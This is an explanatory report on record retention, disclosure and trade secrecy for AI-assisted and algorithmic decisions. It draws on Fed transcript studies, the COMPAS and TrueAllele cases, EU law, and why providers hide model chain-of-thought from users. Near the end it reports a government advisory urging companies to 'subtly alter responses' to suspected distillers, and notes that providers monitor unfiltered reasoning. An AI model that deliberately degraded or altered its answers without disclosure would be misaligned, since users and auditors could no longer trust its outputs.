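| Short retention, such as 30 days | Only the finished work, unless somebody saved the record in time | Many errors come to light too late |
| Access-controlled log | The full record, if the holder or a court allows it | The holder may refuse access or delete the log |
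| Hashed log | Whether a text that somebody kept matches the original | It can't bring back a lost text |
| Zero retention | The finished work, and how the same tool behaves now | Nobody can see what happened the first time |

Zero retention does little harm when the error can be found from the finished work alone, as with a made-up citation. It is a poor choice when AI is used to select documents or write police reports, because the errors may not be visible in the result. Running the tool again only partly makes up for the missing records, because it may give a different answer or the provider may have changed the model.

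Short retention works only if people request the records quickly. By CLF's account of the timing, a log that kept entries for 30 days would no longer have held the Oreskes team's prompts when Shell asked for them.

For most professional work, the best compromise is probably an access-controlled log with a deletion date that a litigation hold can suspend. If the log's holder also gives hashes of the records to someone independent at the start, an auditor can detect later changes without the independent party reading the text. The deletion date should depend on how long errors usually take to surface. A convicted defendant may challenge a police report years after an officer wrote it, so it makes sense that California requires police to keep the draft for as long as they keep the report.

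## Does recording deliberation change it?

Recording a discussion can change it. In 1993 the members of the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, learned that transcripts of their private meetings existed and might become public. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, found that members then asked fewer questions and quoted more figures. Economists still disagree about whether this improved the committee's decisions. There is much less evidence about how people behave when they know somebody may read their AI prompts.

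The answer affects how much an organisation should record. If police officers wrote worse reports because their department kept the AI's first draft, that would be a reason not to keep it.

### Candour and carelessness

In 1993 Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, gave Congress the usual argument for privacy. His committee tested new ideas in debate and rejected many of them. He said it could not work well if members had to worry that their "half-thought-through, but nonetheless potentially valuable, notions" would soon be public. James Madison had said much the same about the convention that wrote the US Constitution in secret in 1787.

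The argument applies even to people with nothing shameful to hide. Colleagues can improve an uncertain idea only after someone voices it, and many such ideas turn out to be wrong. A person who will be judged by outsiders for her wrong ideas does better to keep quiet until she is sure, so her colleagues don't hear her good uncertain ideas either.

However, people who expect no scrutiny may not prepare, or may put their own interests first. Secrecy also doesn't stop them worrying about their reputations. Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, model a committee of three experts who should change a policy only if all three have favourable evidence. The public can't see their debate, but it takes a change as a sign that they agreed, which makes them look competent. They may therefore change the policy when only two have favourable evidence.

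### What governments and judges can keep private

In the United States, the deliberative process privilege lets federal agencies withhold drafts, advice and recommendations that officials wrote while making a decision. An agency generally has to release any facts it can separate from the advice. A memo can lose protection if the agency adopts it as the official explanation for what it did. In a lawsuit, a judge can override the privilege if the other side's need is great enough. Since 2016, agencies have been unable to use it to refuse freedom of information requests for records at least 25 years old.

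Presidents have a related privilege, which the Supreme Court recognised in United States v. Nixon (1974). *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) quotes the Court's reasoning that "those who expect public dissemination of their remarks may well temper candor". The Court attributed this to "human experience" and cited no data. It still ordered Nixon to hand over the White House tapes, because prosecutors needed them for a criminal trial.

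Judges have stronger protection. The federal Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to courts, and the Supreme Court said in United States v. Morgan (1941) that nobody should question a judge about her mental processes. But judges usually have to give reasons for important rulings, and a higher court can reverse a ruling if the reasons are bad. Others can therefore check a ruling without a record of how the judge reached it.

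Private deliberation can hide a lot of disagreement. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, when the dissent rate was 40 per cent in the justices' private votes but only 9 per cent in their official decisions. Privacy may have helped the justices speak freely, but it also made the court look much more united to the public than it was.

### Prat's model

Prat's model shows how an employer can get worse advice by watching an adviser more closely. It distinguishes between the employer seeing what the adviser chose (the action) and seeing how well it turned out (the consequence).

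To illustrate Prat's main example, suppose the choice is whether to raise interest rates or hold them. Each choice is right half the time, and half of all advisers are good. Good advisers always recognise when a rise is needed, but when holding is right, their evidence is no better than a coin toss. Bad advisers' evidence is never better than a coin toss. Advisers don't know which kind they are, and they want the employer to think they are good.

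Suppose first that the employer sees only whether the advice was right. An adviser then looks better if she is right and worse if she is wrong, so she follows her evidence. Across all advisers, the advice is right five times out of eight.

Now suppose that the employer also sees what each adviser recommended. If advisers went on following their evidence, the employer would judge them like this:

| Recommendation | What was right | Chance that the adviser is good |
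|---|---|---|
| Raise | Raise | 2 in 3 |
| Raise | Hold | 1 in 2 |
| Hold | Raise | 0 |
| Hold | Hold | 1 in 2 |

The third row is zero because a good adviser never misses a necessary rise. If holding was right, either recommendation leaves the adviser with the same reputation, but if a rise was right, recommending one makes her look much better. She therefore recommends a rise even when her evidence favours holding. Other advisers do the same, so their advice is now right only half the time, and the employer can no longer learn anything from it or tell good advisers from bad ones.

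This happens only when one recommendation is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good advisers also recognised at least three-quarters of the cases in which holding was right, advisers would again benefit from following the evidence. The employer could then watch the recommendations without making them worse, and would learn more about which advisers were good.

Seeing the consequences discourages conformity because an adviser who ignores her evidence is more likely to fail. An employer should therefore wait until the consequence is known before looking at the action. Prat notes that Sweden, despite its strong tradition of open government, doesn't release information about a public decision until officials have implemented it.

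However, Fox and Van Weelden find in *Costly transparency* that showing consequences can make decisions worse when some mistakes do more harm than others. An adviser who wants to be right as often as possible may choose the most likely answer, even though a cautious choice would avoid a rare disaster.

For an auditor of AI-assisted work, testing a sample of rejected documents is closer to observing a consequence, while reading the prompts is closer to observing an action. Prat's model somewhat supports testing the sample first. But his advisers receive their evidence without effort, so the model leaves out the main reason for watching people, which is that they may be lazy. The Fed's experience is useful because its members could change both how hard they prepared and how freely they spoke.

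### The transcripts at the Fed

Since the 1970s, Fed staff had taped the committee's meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed nothing survived once the minutes were finished. Staff did reuse the tapes, but they kept typed transcripts. Most members learned about the transcripts only in October 1993, when Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and later agreed to do the same for new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were private with what they said once they expected publication.

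Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, examined whether members became less willing to disagree with Greenspan. In the meetings they studied, from 1989 to 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate and the other members responded. The transcripts show whether each member disagreed aloud, even if she later voted with him. Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to voice disagreement after 1993, and that economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts did not explain the change.

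Swank and colleagues counted how often members disagreed aloud in the same data, excluding 1993 and non-voting members. Members did so in 48 of 325 cases before the change and 27 of 320 after it, a fall from about 15 to 8 per cent.

Dissents in the official votes fell even more steeply, from 35 to 13, which complicates this result. The Fed had always published these votes, so the discovery of the transcripts gave members no obvious new reason to change how they voted. Meade and Stasavage report that the transcripts had no effect on votes in their statistical model, but the raw counts suggest that members were also agreeing more for other reasons. Gardner and Woolley (2017) suggest in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* that new members were more moderate and that Greenspan may have worked harder to get agreement.

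Besides looking at disagreement, Hansen and colleagues used software to count words, questions and numbers and to sort the members' remarks by topic. They also analyzed two parts of each meeting separately. In the first, members described the state of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing to do. In the second, they responded to the rate Greenspan wanted, which left more room for improvisation. The table gives the average change per member from the four years before the discovery to the four years after it.

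| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Up 10% (weak evidence) | Up 30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | Down 16% |
| Questions | No clear change | Down 29% |
| Numbers quoted | Up 53% | Up 45% |

Fed committee members were giving longer, more scripted speeches and talking to each other less. Some of this may have had causes other than recording. The Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which could have removed short interruptions, and monetary policy may have been getting more technical anyway.

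Hansen and colleagues therefore also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more, while a change in the economy or in editing should affect everyone. In the discussion of the economy, a member with 20 years' less experience at the Fed than a veteran increased her use of numbers by an extra 48 per cent or so of the earlier average and covered a wider range of topics, which looks like better preparation. In the discussion of policy, however, her questions fell by an extra 52 per cent and her statements by an extra 34 per cent, and she kept to fewer topics. When Hansen and colleagues repeated the test as if the change had happened in October 1990, they found almost no such differences.

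The evidence that newcomers disagreed less is weaker. Hansen and colleagues estimated each member's willingness to disagree from the topics she talked about, and on this measure newcomers became slightly more likely to go along with Greenspan. When the researchers used Meade and Stasavage's record of actual disagreements, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

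### Did the committee get better or worse?

Hansen and colleagues weighed the extra preparation against the extra conformity by measuring newcomers' influence, which they defined as how well the topics a newcomer raised predicted what others talked about later. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, including over Greenspan, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. This is reasonable evidence that newcomers had more to contribute, but colleagues can take up a topic without learning anything from it. Hansen and colleagues also say their result doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

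Gardner and Woolley found no lasting harm. They searched the transcripts from 1978 to 2007 for words and phrases that people use when they give reasons. The share of sentences containing them rose from 14.3 per cent before the change to 18.6 per cent after it, but the rise had started when Greenspan took over in 1987. Once they controlled for who was chair, publication had no significant effect. Their method is better at detecting whether members explained themselves than whether they were candid, since a cautious speech can be full of reasons.

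The frank discussion may also have moved out of the recorded meetings. Greenspan had predicted that members would settle matters in private before the committee met, and Swank and colleagues argue that they did. The Fed's governors, who work in the same building as the chair, disagreed with him aloud 17 times before the change and five times after it. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described board meetings held the day before as a much truer exchange of views than the committee meeting. But Meyer joined in 1996, so his account can't show that publication caused these board meetings. Hansen and colleagues also found stronger effects when they left the governors out, so private meetings in Washington probably don't fully explain them. The American lawyers who hired second sets of experts before 2010 avoided disclosure in a similar way.

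In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) make the most direct attempt to judge the decisions themselves. They used 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. They agree that publication reduced disagreement on average, but in their model it also made correct recommendations more likely overall, with better advice in recessions and worse advice in booms. This was mainly because members who wanted to look competent and unbiased held back their personal leanings towards higher or lower rates.

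Meade and Stasavage treat a fall in disagreement as a loss, but it could be an improvement if some of the earlier disagreement came from bias. However, nobody can observe the right interest rate directly, so Iaryczower and colleagues have to infer it, and their conclusion depends on how good their model is.

Together, the studies give good evidence that publication made the meetings more formal and better prepared, and weaker evidence that it suppressed useful dissent. They don't support Greenspan's prediction that meetings would become nearly unproductive. But the Fed waits five years to publish, while an opponent in a lawsuit might read a chat within months, and faster disclosure could have a larger effect.

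The Bank of England has tried to get the benefits of both privacy and publication. Its interest-rate committee debates freely on the first day of a meeting and gives prepared explanations on the second. In 2015 the Bank decided to publish transcripts of only the second day, eight years after the meeting. Hansen and colleagues think this makes sense because members do their thinking before the second day, and publishing that day's transcript gives them a reason to argue carefully. The drawback is that outsiders can't check whether the explanations match the debate.

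### Officials and judges who use chatbots

Some officials have already had to disclose their AI chats. In March 2025 *New Scientist* used Britain's freedom of information law to get ChatGPT records from Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. Later that year, reporters in Washington state used public-records requests to get thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from city officials in Everett and Bellingham. The officials had used ChatGPT for tasks such as drafting emails to residents.

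Judges have also answered questions about AI use without having to disclose their deliberations. In July 2025 two federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, withdrew orders that contained serious errors. Senator Chuck Grassley asked them whether AI was responsible. They replied that a law clerk in Wingate's office had used Perplexity and an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT, and that the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. Lawyers had already found the errors by reading the orders, but the judges' replies explained how the errors got there, which was enough to show that the courts needed better review.

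None of these cases shows whether people write different prompts when they expect someone to read them, and direct evidence seems scarce. The Fed studies are an imperfect guide because committee members were also performing for one another, while a person using a chatbot is usually alone. They provide no evidence about how training changes a model's own chain of thought.

Researchers could run a similar comparison if an organisation had kept its staff's chats from before and after the staff learned that outsiders might read them. The researchers would need to consider the questions people stopped asking as well as any improvement in the work, and look for signs that staff had moved their more awkward questions to personal accounts.

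## Can a trade secret block a demand for an explanation?

A company can sometimes use a trade secret to avoid explaining how its software reached a result, but courts have started to make this harder. The EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that a company claiming such a secret must show it to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the affected person may learn. American criminal courts disagree. Wisconsin's highest court allowed a secret risk score in sentencing in 2016. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court gave the defence access to secret DNA software that eighteen other courts had refused to let outsiders examine.

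### What makes information a trade secret

Information is a trade secret in EU law if it meets three conditions. People who normally deal with that kind of information must not generally know it or be able to get it easily, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its holder must protect it. American law is much the same. A bank's scoring formula could meet these conditions, as could a carefully developed prompt or the reasoning that an AI provider hides from its users.

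A company can tell its engineers and suppliers a formula in confidence without losing trade secret protection. The formula also stays protected if the company shows it to an opponent's expert under a protective order, provided that the expert doesn't work for a rival and the court keeps the papers out of its public file. The company loses protection if somebody publishes the formula or competitors learn it.

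In lawsuits over stolen secrets, the EU's trade secrets directive lets judges limit who reads the documents and attends the hearings, and remove secret passages from the published judgment. However, they have to give access to at least one person from each party as well as the lawyers, so they can't restrict a secret to outside lawyers as American judges sometimes do.

### Contesting a decision and testing a system

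A customer who has been refused credit needs to know what data was used about her, which facts counted against her, and what would have changed the result, so that she can understand the refusal and tell whether she can dispute it. A few plain sentences may be enough to explain this. An auditor wants to know how often the system is wrong and whether it treats some groups worse than others, which requires many people's results and sometimes the code, but not necessarily the reason for any one refusal.

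The customer can do little with thousands of lines of code. The auditor can't work out an error rate from one customer's explanation, and even an accurate explanation doesn't show that the system works well. For example, a lender may truthfully tell a customer that her postcode counted against her, even if postcodes predict repayment poorly.

### Eric Loomis's risk score

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that the company Northpointe designed to predict reoffending. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, and sentenced him to six years of confinement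 and five of supervision.

Northpointe considered how COMPAS weighed its factors a trade secret and would not disclose it. Loomis argued that this violated his constitutional right to a sentence based on accurate information. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). The vote was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

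The justices reasoned that Loomis could check the COMPAS report's 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his number of arrests (12), and could argue that the scores were wrong. They also distinguished his case from Gardner v. Florida (1977), in which a judge passed a death sentence based partly on information the defence had never seen, because Loomis had seen the same COMPAS report as his judge.

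That answers the complaint that the judge knew more than the defendant, but it doesn't make the score more accurate. If COMPAS gave far too much weight to arrests, the score could be wrong even if all 21 answers were right, and nobody in the courtroom could have noticed. A defence expert testified that the judge did not know whether the program was comparing Loomis with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

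The justices did limit how judges may use the scores. A score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether he can live safely under supervision. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about four things:

- The developer has used secrecy to avoid disclosing how the program weighs factors.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has validated it for Wisconsin.
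- Some studies have raised questions about whether it rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

These warnings are better than nothing, but a judge can't tell from them whether a defendant's score is too high or too low, so he has to guess how much to discount it. The ruling was easier to reach because the sentencing judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS. The US Supreme Court later declined to hear the case.

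Outsiders could still test COMPAS without knowing the secret. The news organisation ProPublica analysed data on about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that the program wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than it did white defendants. Northpointe disputes this conclusion. This kind of study needs only the scores and a record of who reoffended. It can help an auditor judge the system, but it couldn't have shown whether Loomis's score was wrong.

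### Corey Pickett and the DNA software

In April 2017, two police officers in Jersey City saw two men fire into a crowd, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. They arrested Corey Pickett and another man nearby, and found two handguns and a ski mask along the routes the men had taken. The DNA samples from the guns did not meet the criteria for ordinary analysis. Prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to one of the guns and the mask.

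TrueAllele reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data would be under two explanations:

Likelihood ratio = probability of the data if the suspect contributed DNA ÷ probability of the data if an unrelated person did instead

A ratio of 1,000 means the data would be a thousand times more probable if the suspect had contributed DNA than if the suspect had not. The result depends on assumptions built into the program, such as how often pieces of DNA go undetected in a small sample.

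New Jersey's courts had not yet accepted TrueAllele, so the trial judge held a hearing on whether scientists in the relevant fields generally accept it. Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code and for records of its testing and bugs. Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics and the prosecution's expert, objected that the code would be valuable to at least ten other groups that had developed similar software. He also thought the defence didn't need the code, because Cybergenetics had published its method, could point to more than thirty validation studies and publications, and let people test the program online. He estimated that reading all 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

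Cybergenetics offered an inspection on strict terms. The defence's expert, Nathaniel Adams, could view the code under supervision and take handwritten notes, and a breach of the terms would automatically cost $1 million. Adams said he needed to run the code as well as read it. Perlin's own estimate supports Adams, since nobody could properly review that much code with pen and paper before a trial.

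The trial judge refused the defence's request. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court reversed this decision. It agreed that the code was a trade secret but ordered its disclosure under a protective order and left the terms to the trial judge. The appeals judges noted that a model order for patent cases in northern California, where the financial stakes can be enormous, contains no automatic penalty like the one Cybergenetics wanted.

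To get the code, a defendant must show a "particularized need". The trial judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, how specific it is, how the court can protect the secret, and anything else particular to the case.

The Appellate Division gave little weight to the validation studies. Only seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin had written six of them and advised on the seventh. None showed whether the code correctly carried out the published method. The judges also pointed to faults in two similar programs. New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) had removed some DNA locations from its calculations without telling users, and a coding error in STRmix had affected 60 cases.

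FST is the better example because examining its code was crucial to finding its faults, even though the program had already gone through several validation studies. With STRmix, the judges conceded that testing, not reading the code, had first revealed the errors, and STRmix (2021) complained that several briefs in the case contained incorrect information about its software.

The judges also thought that likelihood ratios were unusually hard to test because, unlike a breathalyser reading, they have no true value to compare with. This is true of a single ratio, but the program as a whole can still be tested. A laboratory can mix DNA from known people and use the program to calculate ratios for people who did not contribute. If the ratios are sound, no more than about one in 1,000 of these people should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. An auditor could run this test without the code, but only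 on the kinds of sample she thought to try. FST removed data only when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97, so a test that rarely met this condition could easily have missed the fault.

### Wexler's case against the privilege

Many American states let the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it in court, usually with an exception if secrecy would conceal fraud or cause injustice. ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* reports that courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington have relied on this privilege to deny defendants the source code of forensic software.

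The law professor Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that trade secret privilege should not exist in criminal cases. She thinks it has little basis in legal history and is unnecessary, because a protective order can keep the secret from competitors. The privilege also protects secrets more strongly than trade secret law does elsewhere. A company can sue a rival who steals its formula, but it can't stop someone from working the formula out by studying the product. With the privilege, the company can withhold the formula even from a defendant who only wants to check the evidence against him.

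Samuelson (2017) points out in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases* that judges created the privilege in most states and so could also correct it. Lawmakers have twice put forward Wexler's proposal in a federal bill, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, according to Wexler (2025).

Vendors fear that disclosure will lead to theft and lost sales. Even with protective orders, the risk grows with every case. If each disclosure had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak from 200 disclosures would be about 18 per cent. Vendors could also say that they wouldn't develop such tools without secrecy, but the law professor Natalie Ram argues that this kind of software doesn't need trade secrecy to attract enough innovation, according to Written Description (2017), a blog on patent law.

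Wexler has the better argument when the prosecution relies on the software. The state can choose another vendor or insist on access to the code when it buys the product, but the defendant has no say. Courts could also reduce the risk of leaks by ordering a single independent review for many cases. New Jersey's Supreme Court did this with a breathalyser in State v. Chun (2008), and the reviewers found significant errors in the code. Such a review would have to be repeated as the software changed. For example, a group supporting Pickett pointed out that the version of TrueAllele used in his case was newer than every validation study.

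Pickett's victory gives defendants less than Wexler wants, because they still have to prove a particular need for the code. Pickett had a 24-page declaration from an expert who had reviewed similar programs, and a defendant without such a declaration might fail.

### What Dun & Bradstreet owed its customer

An Austrian woman, called CK in court papers, could not get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached this result. The company gave her a score that suggested very good credit and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more.

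Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, because its main purpose is to let the person challenge the decision.

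Disclosing only an algorithm therefore isn't enough, and neither is describing every step in detail. CK could not have challenged a formula she didn't understand. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that it would have accepted her if she had missed one fewer payment. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why CK's good score differed from the assessment that led to her being refused.

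Explanations like these can gradually reveal a secret. Suppose a simple scoring system multiplies each of ten facts about an applicant by a secret weight, adds up the results and accepts anyone above a cut-off. If the company told ten different applicants exactly what change would have brought them to the cut-off, someone who collected all ten answers could usually work out every weight relative to the cut-off. Rounded answers would make this harder, and many systems are more complicated, but a company's concern about precise explanations is sometimes legitimate.

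When a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, the company must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the customer's rights against the company's and decides how much to disclose. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that, as a general rule, denied access when disclosure would compromise a business secret, because EU law requires a decision in each case.

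The Vienna court that referred the case to the Court of Justice worried that companies could give false explanations that nobody could check. The expert it appointed wanted CK to get the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not grant CK all of this. But a court or authority that sees the material can check the company's explanation against what the company actually did, even if CK can't.

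### The EU AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so a company might avoid it by having an employee make the final decision. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also covers decisions people make based on the output of most of the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, including those used in recruitment. A person affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her this right.

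Article 74 of the EU AI Act gives the national authorities that supervise high-risk AI full access to the documentation and data sets used to develop it. They can also get the source code, but only if they need it to assess whether a system meets the Act's requirements and have found other tests and documents insufficient. Article 78 requires authorities to keep trade secrets confidential, request only data they strictly need and delete it when they no longer need it.

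This division is sensible because the applicant gets an explanation she can use and the authority can examine the code without publishing it. But it is untested, and the articles will probably have little practical effect before the Act's main duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027.

### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027. The state's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

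The two laws have nearly identical rules on redaction. A developer may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) reports that New York's original version required a large developer to keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was in use, plus five years.

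These descriptions resemble a privilege log, but no opposing party has the right to challenge them and no judge routinely reads the hidden text. In California, compliance will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but members of the public can't sue under the Act.

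Developers also have to send state officials reports of serious incidents and summaries of some risk assessments, which are exempt from public-records requests. So officials may learn more than the public, although the companies write the summaries. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the state's new AI office consider requiring developers to send it their risk frameworks too.

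### Who decides whether the secret is real?

| Case or law | Who decides whether the secret is real | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Loomis | In practice, Northpointe | Nobody outside the company |
| Pickett | The court, which accepted the claim but still ordered disclosure | The defence's lawyers and experts, under a protective order |
| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | A court or data protection authority | The court or authority, and the customer as far as it allows |
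| EU AI Act, Article 74 | No decision needed, since a real secret is no ground for refusal | The supervising authority, if it meets the conditions for access |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, unless the attorney general challenges it | Usually only the developer |

Letting the company decide is quick and avoids leaks. But it works badly when the information would reveal a fault, because a redacted page looks the same whether the company has removed a valuable formula or a weak safety test. A judge or regulator who reads the full text might notice the difference, but may need technical help. In a case about a €10 phone contract, the Vienna court had to appoint an expert before it could say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose.

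## What does a model's chain of thought show, and why is it hidden?

A model's chain of thought often shows influences that its answer leaves out, but it doesn't show everything that shaped the answer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide the raw text from users and offer summaries instead. One important reason is that rivals could use the raw text to train their own models.

This limits what an auditor can get from the person who used the AI. The drug company's lawyer could hand over her prompts, the answers and perhaps a summary of the reasoning. If she used the model through her firm's own software, she might also have an encrypted copy of the raw reasoning, which neither she nor the auditor could read.

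### From raw text to summary

A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. A reasoning model writes out its working, then uses it to answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, uses the example of finding the largest number that divides both 1,071 and 462. Dividing 1,071 by 462 leaves a remainder of 147, dividing 462 by 147 leaves 21, and 21 divides 147 exactly, so the answer is 21. A model that answers immediately has to reach 21 in a single step. If it writes the steps down, it can use the 147 in the next division, or notice a mistake and start again.

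OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one request.

Users normally see much less than the full chain of thought. At Anthropic, a different model summarizes it for them. Anthropic sends the raw text to the customer's software only in encrypted form, in a field called a signature. When the software sends the signature back with the next message, Anthropic's server decrypts it so that Claude can continue its earlier reasoning.

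A reader could easily mistake a summary of a chain of thought for the original. OpenAI's documentation gives an example for the question "What is the capital of France?" The summary is written in the first person, describes the question as straightforward, and includes the idea of adding "just a hint of that charm" for which Paris is known. The answer is one plain sentence without that addition.

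### What the companies show

The table gives the rules for developers who connect their own software to the models. The details for Google come from its guide to the Gemini models and its *Gemini thinking*, which covers a newer interface.

| Company | What a developer can read | Default | What the encrypted copy holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary | No summary on the newest models | The full reasoning |
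| OpenAI | A summary, on models that support it | No summary | The reasoning tokens |
| Google | A summary | Only the final output | A representation of the reasoning |

All three charge for the full reasoning, so customers pay for text they can't read. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work, since Anthropic warns that several of its models may refuse.

Claude Code's transcripts on a programmer's machine may be in plain text, but the reasoning in them is encrypted, which can surprise people who thought they had a complete record. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, describes looking for the model's reasoning in his saved sessions and finding a 600-character signature with no text.

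When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it chose to show the model's raw reasoning, partly to make Claude's answers easier to understand and check. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the next generation, the Claude 4 models, returned summaries.

### Distillation

OpenAI has hidden raw reasoning since its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024. It gave "competitive advantage" as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train on its work. OpenAI also wanted to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to follow its content rules, and it didn't want users to see that unfiltered text. Anthropic now says that summaries prevent misuse. OpenAI's current guide mentions "safeguards against distillation"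 in explaining why the company discards stored reasoning in some cases, such as when a customer switches to a less capable model.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* explains that reasoning text is especially useful because it teaches the student a method as well as facts. A student trained only on the answer 21 learns very little about division, while one trained on the three steps has an example of a procedure that works for other numbers too.

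In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million of Claude's replies through over 24,000 fake accounts, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare.

The US government made broader accusations that September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI. The advisory accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, but they call these campaigns the core of the companies' development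 strategy and list the extraction of reasoning among the tactics.

Some of the advisory's dates are puzzling. According to the advisory, DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025 using outputs from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models. But both of those American models came out later in 2025, and R1 had been public since January. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or got the period wrong.

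People also disagree about how much distillation matters. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, reports a US official's view that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' output to build competitors.

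Each side has an interest in its own answer. Only the Chinese companies could settle the question for their own models, by training the same model with and without the American outputs. The narrower claim that reasoning text helps a rival is easier to accept, because developers openly train smaller models on such text.

Hiding the reasoning is only a partial defence. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University built a set of 10,750 training examples from about 5,000 answers by o1, even though OpenAI was already hiding the model's raw reasoning. The advisory lists several later Claude models among the targets, so the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic described also appear to have continued after Anthropic switched to summaries.

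The advisory recommends that AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. SecureWorld reports that the warning signs of distillation include frequent switching between models and thousands of queries on a single topic. An independent auditor comparing how several models answer the same legal questions might do both. If a company mistook her for a distiller, she could end up measuring errors the company had introduced on purpose.

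### The case for letting somebody read it

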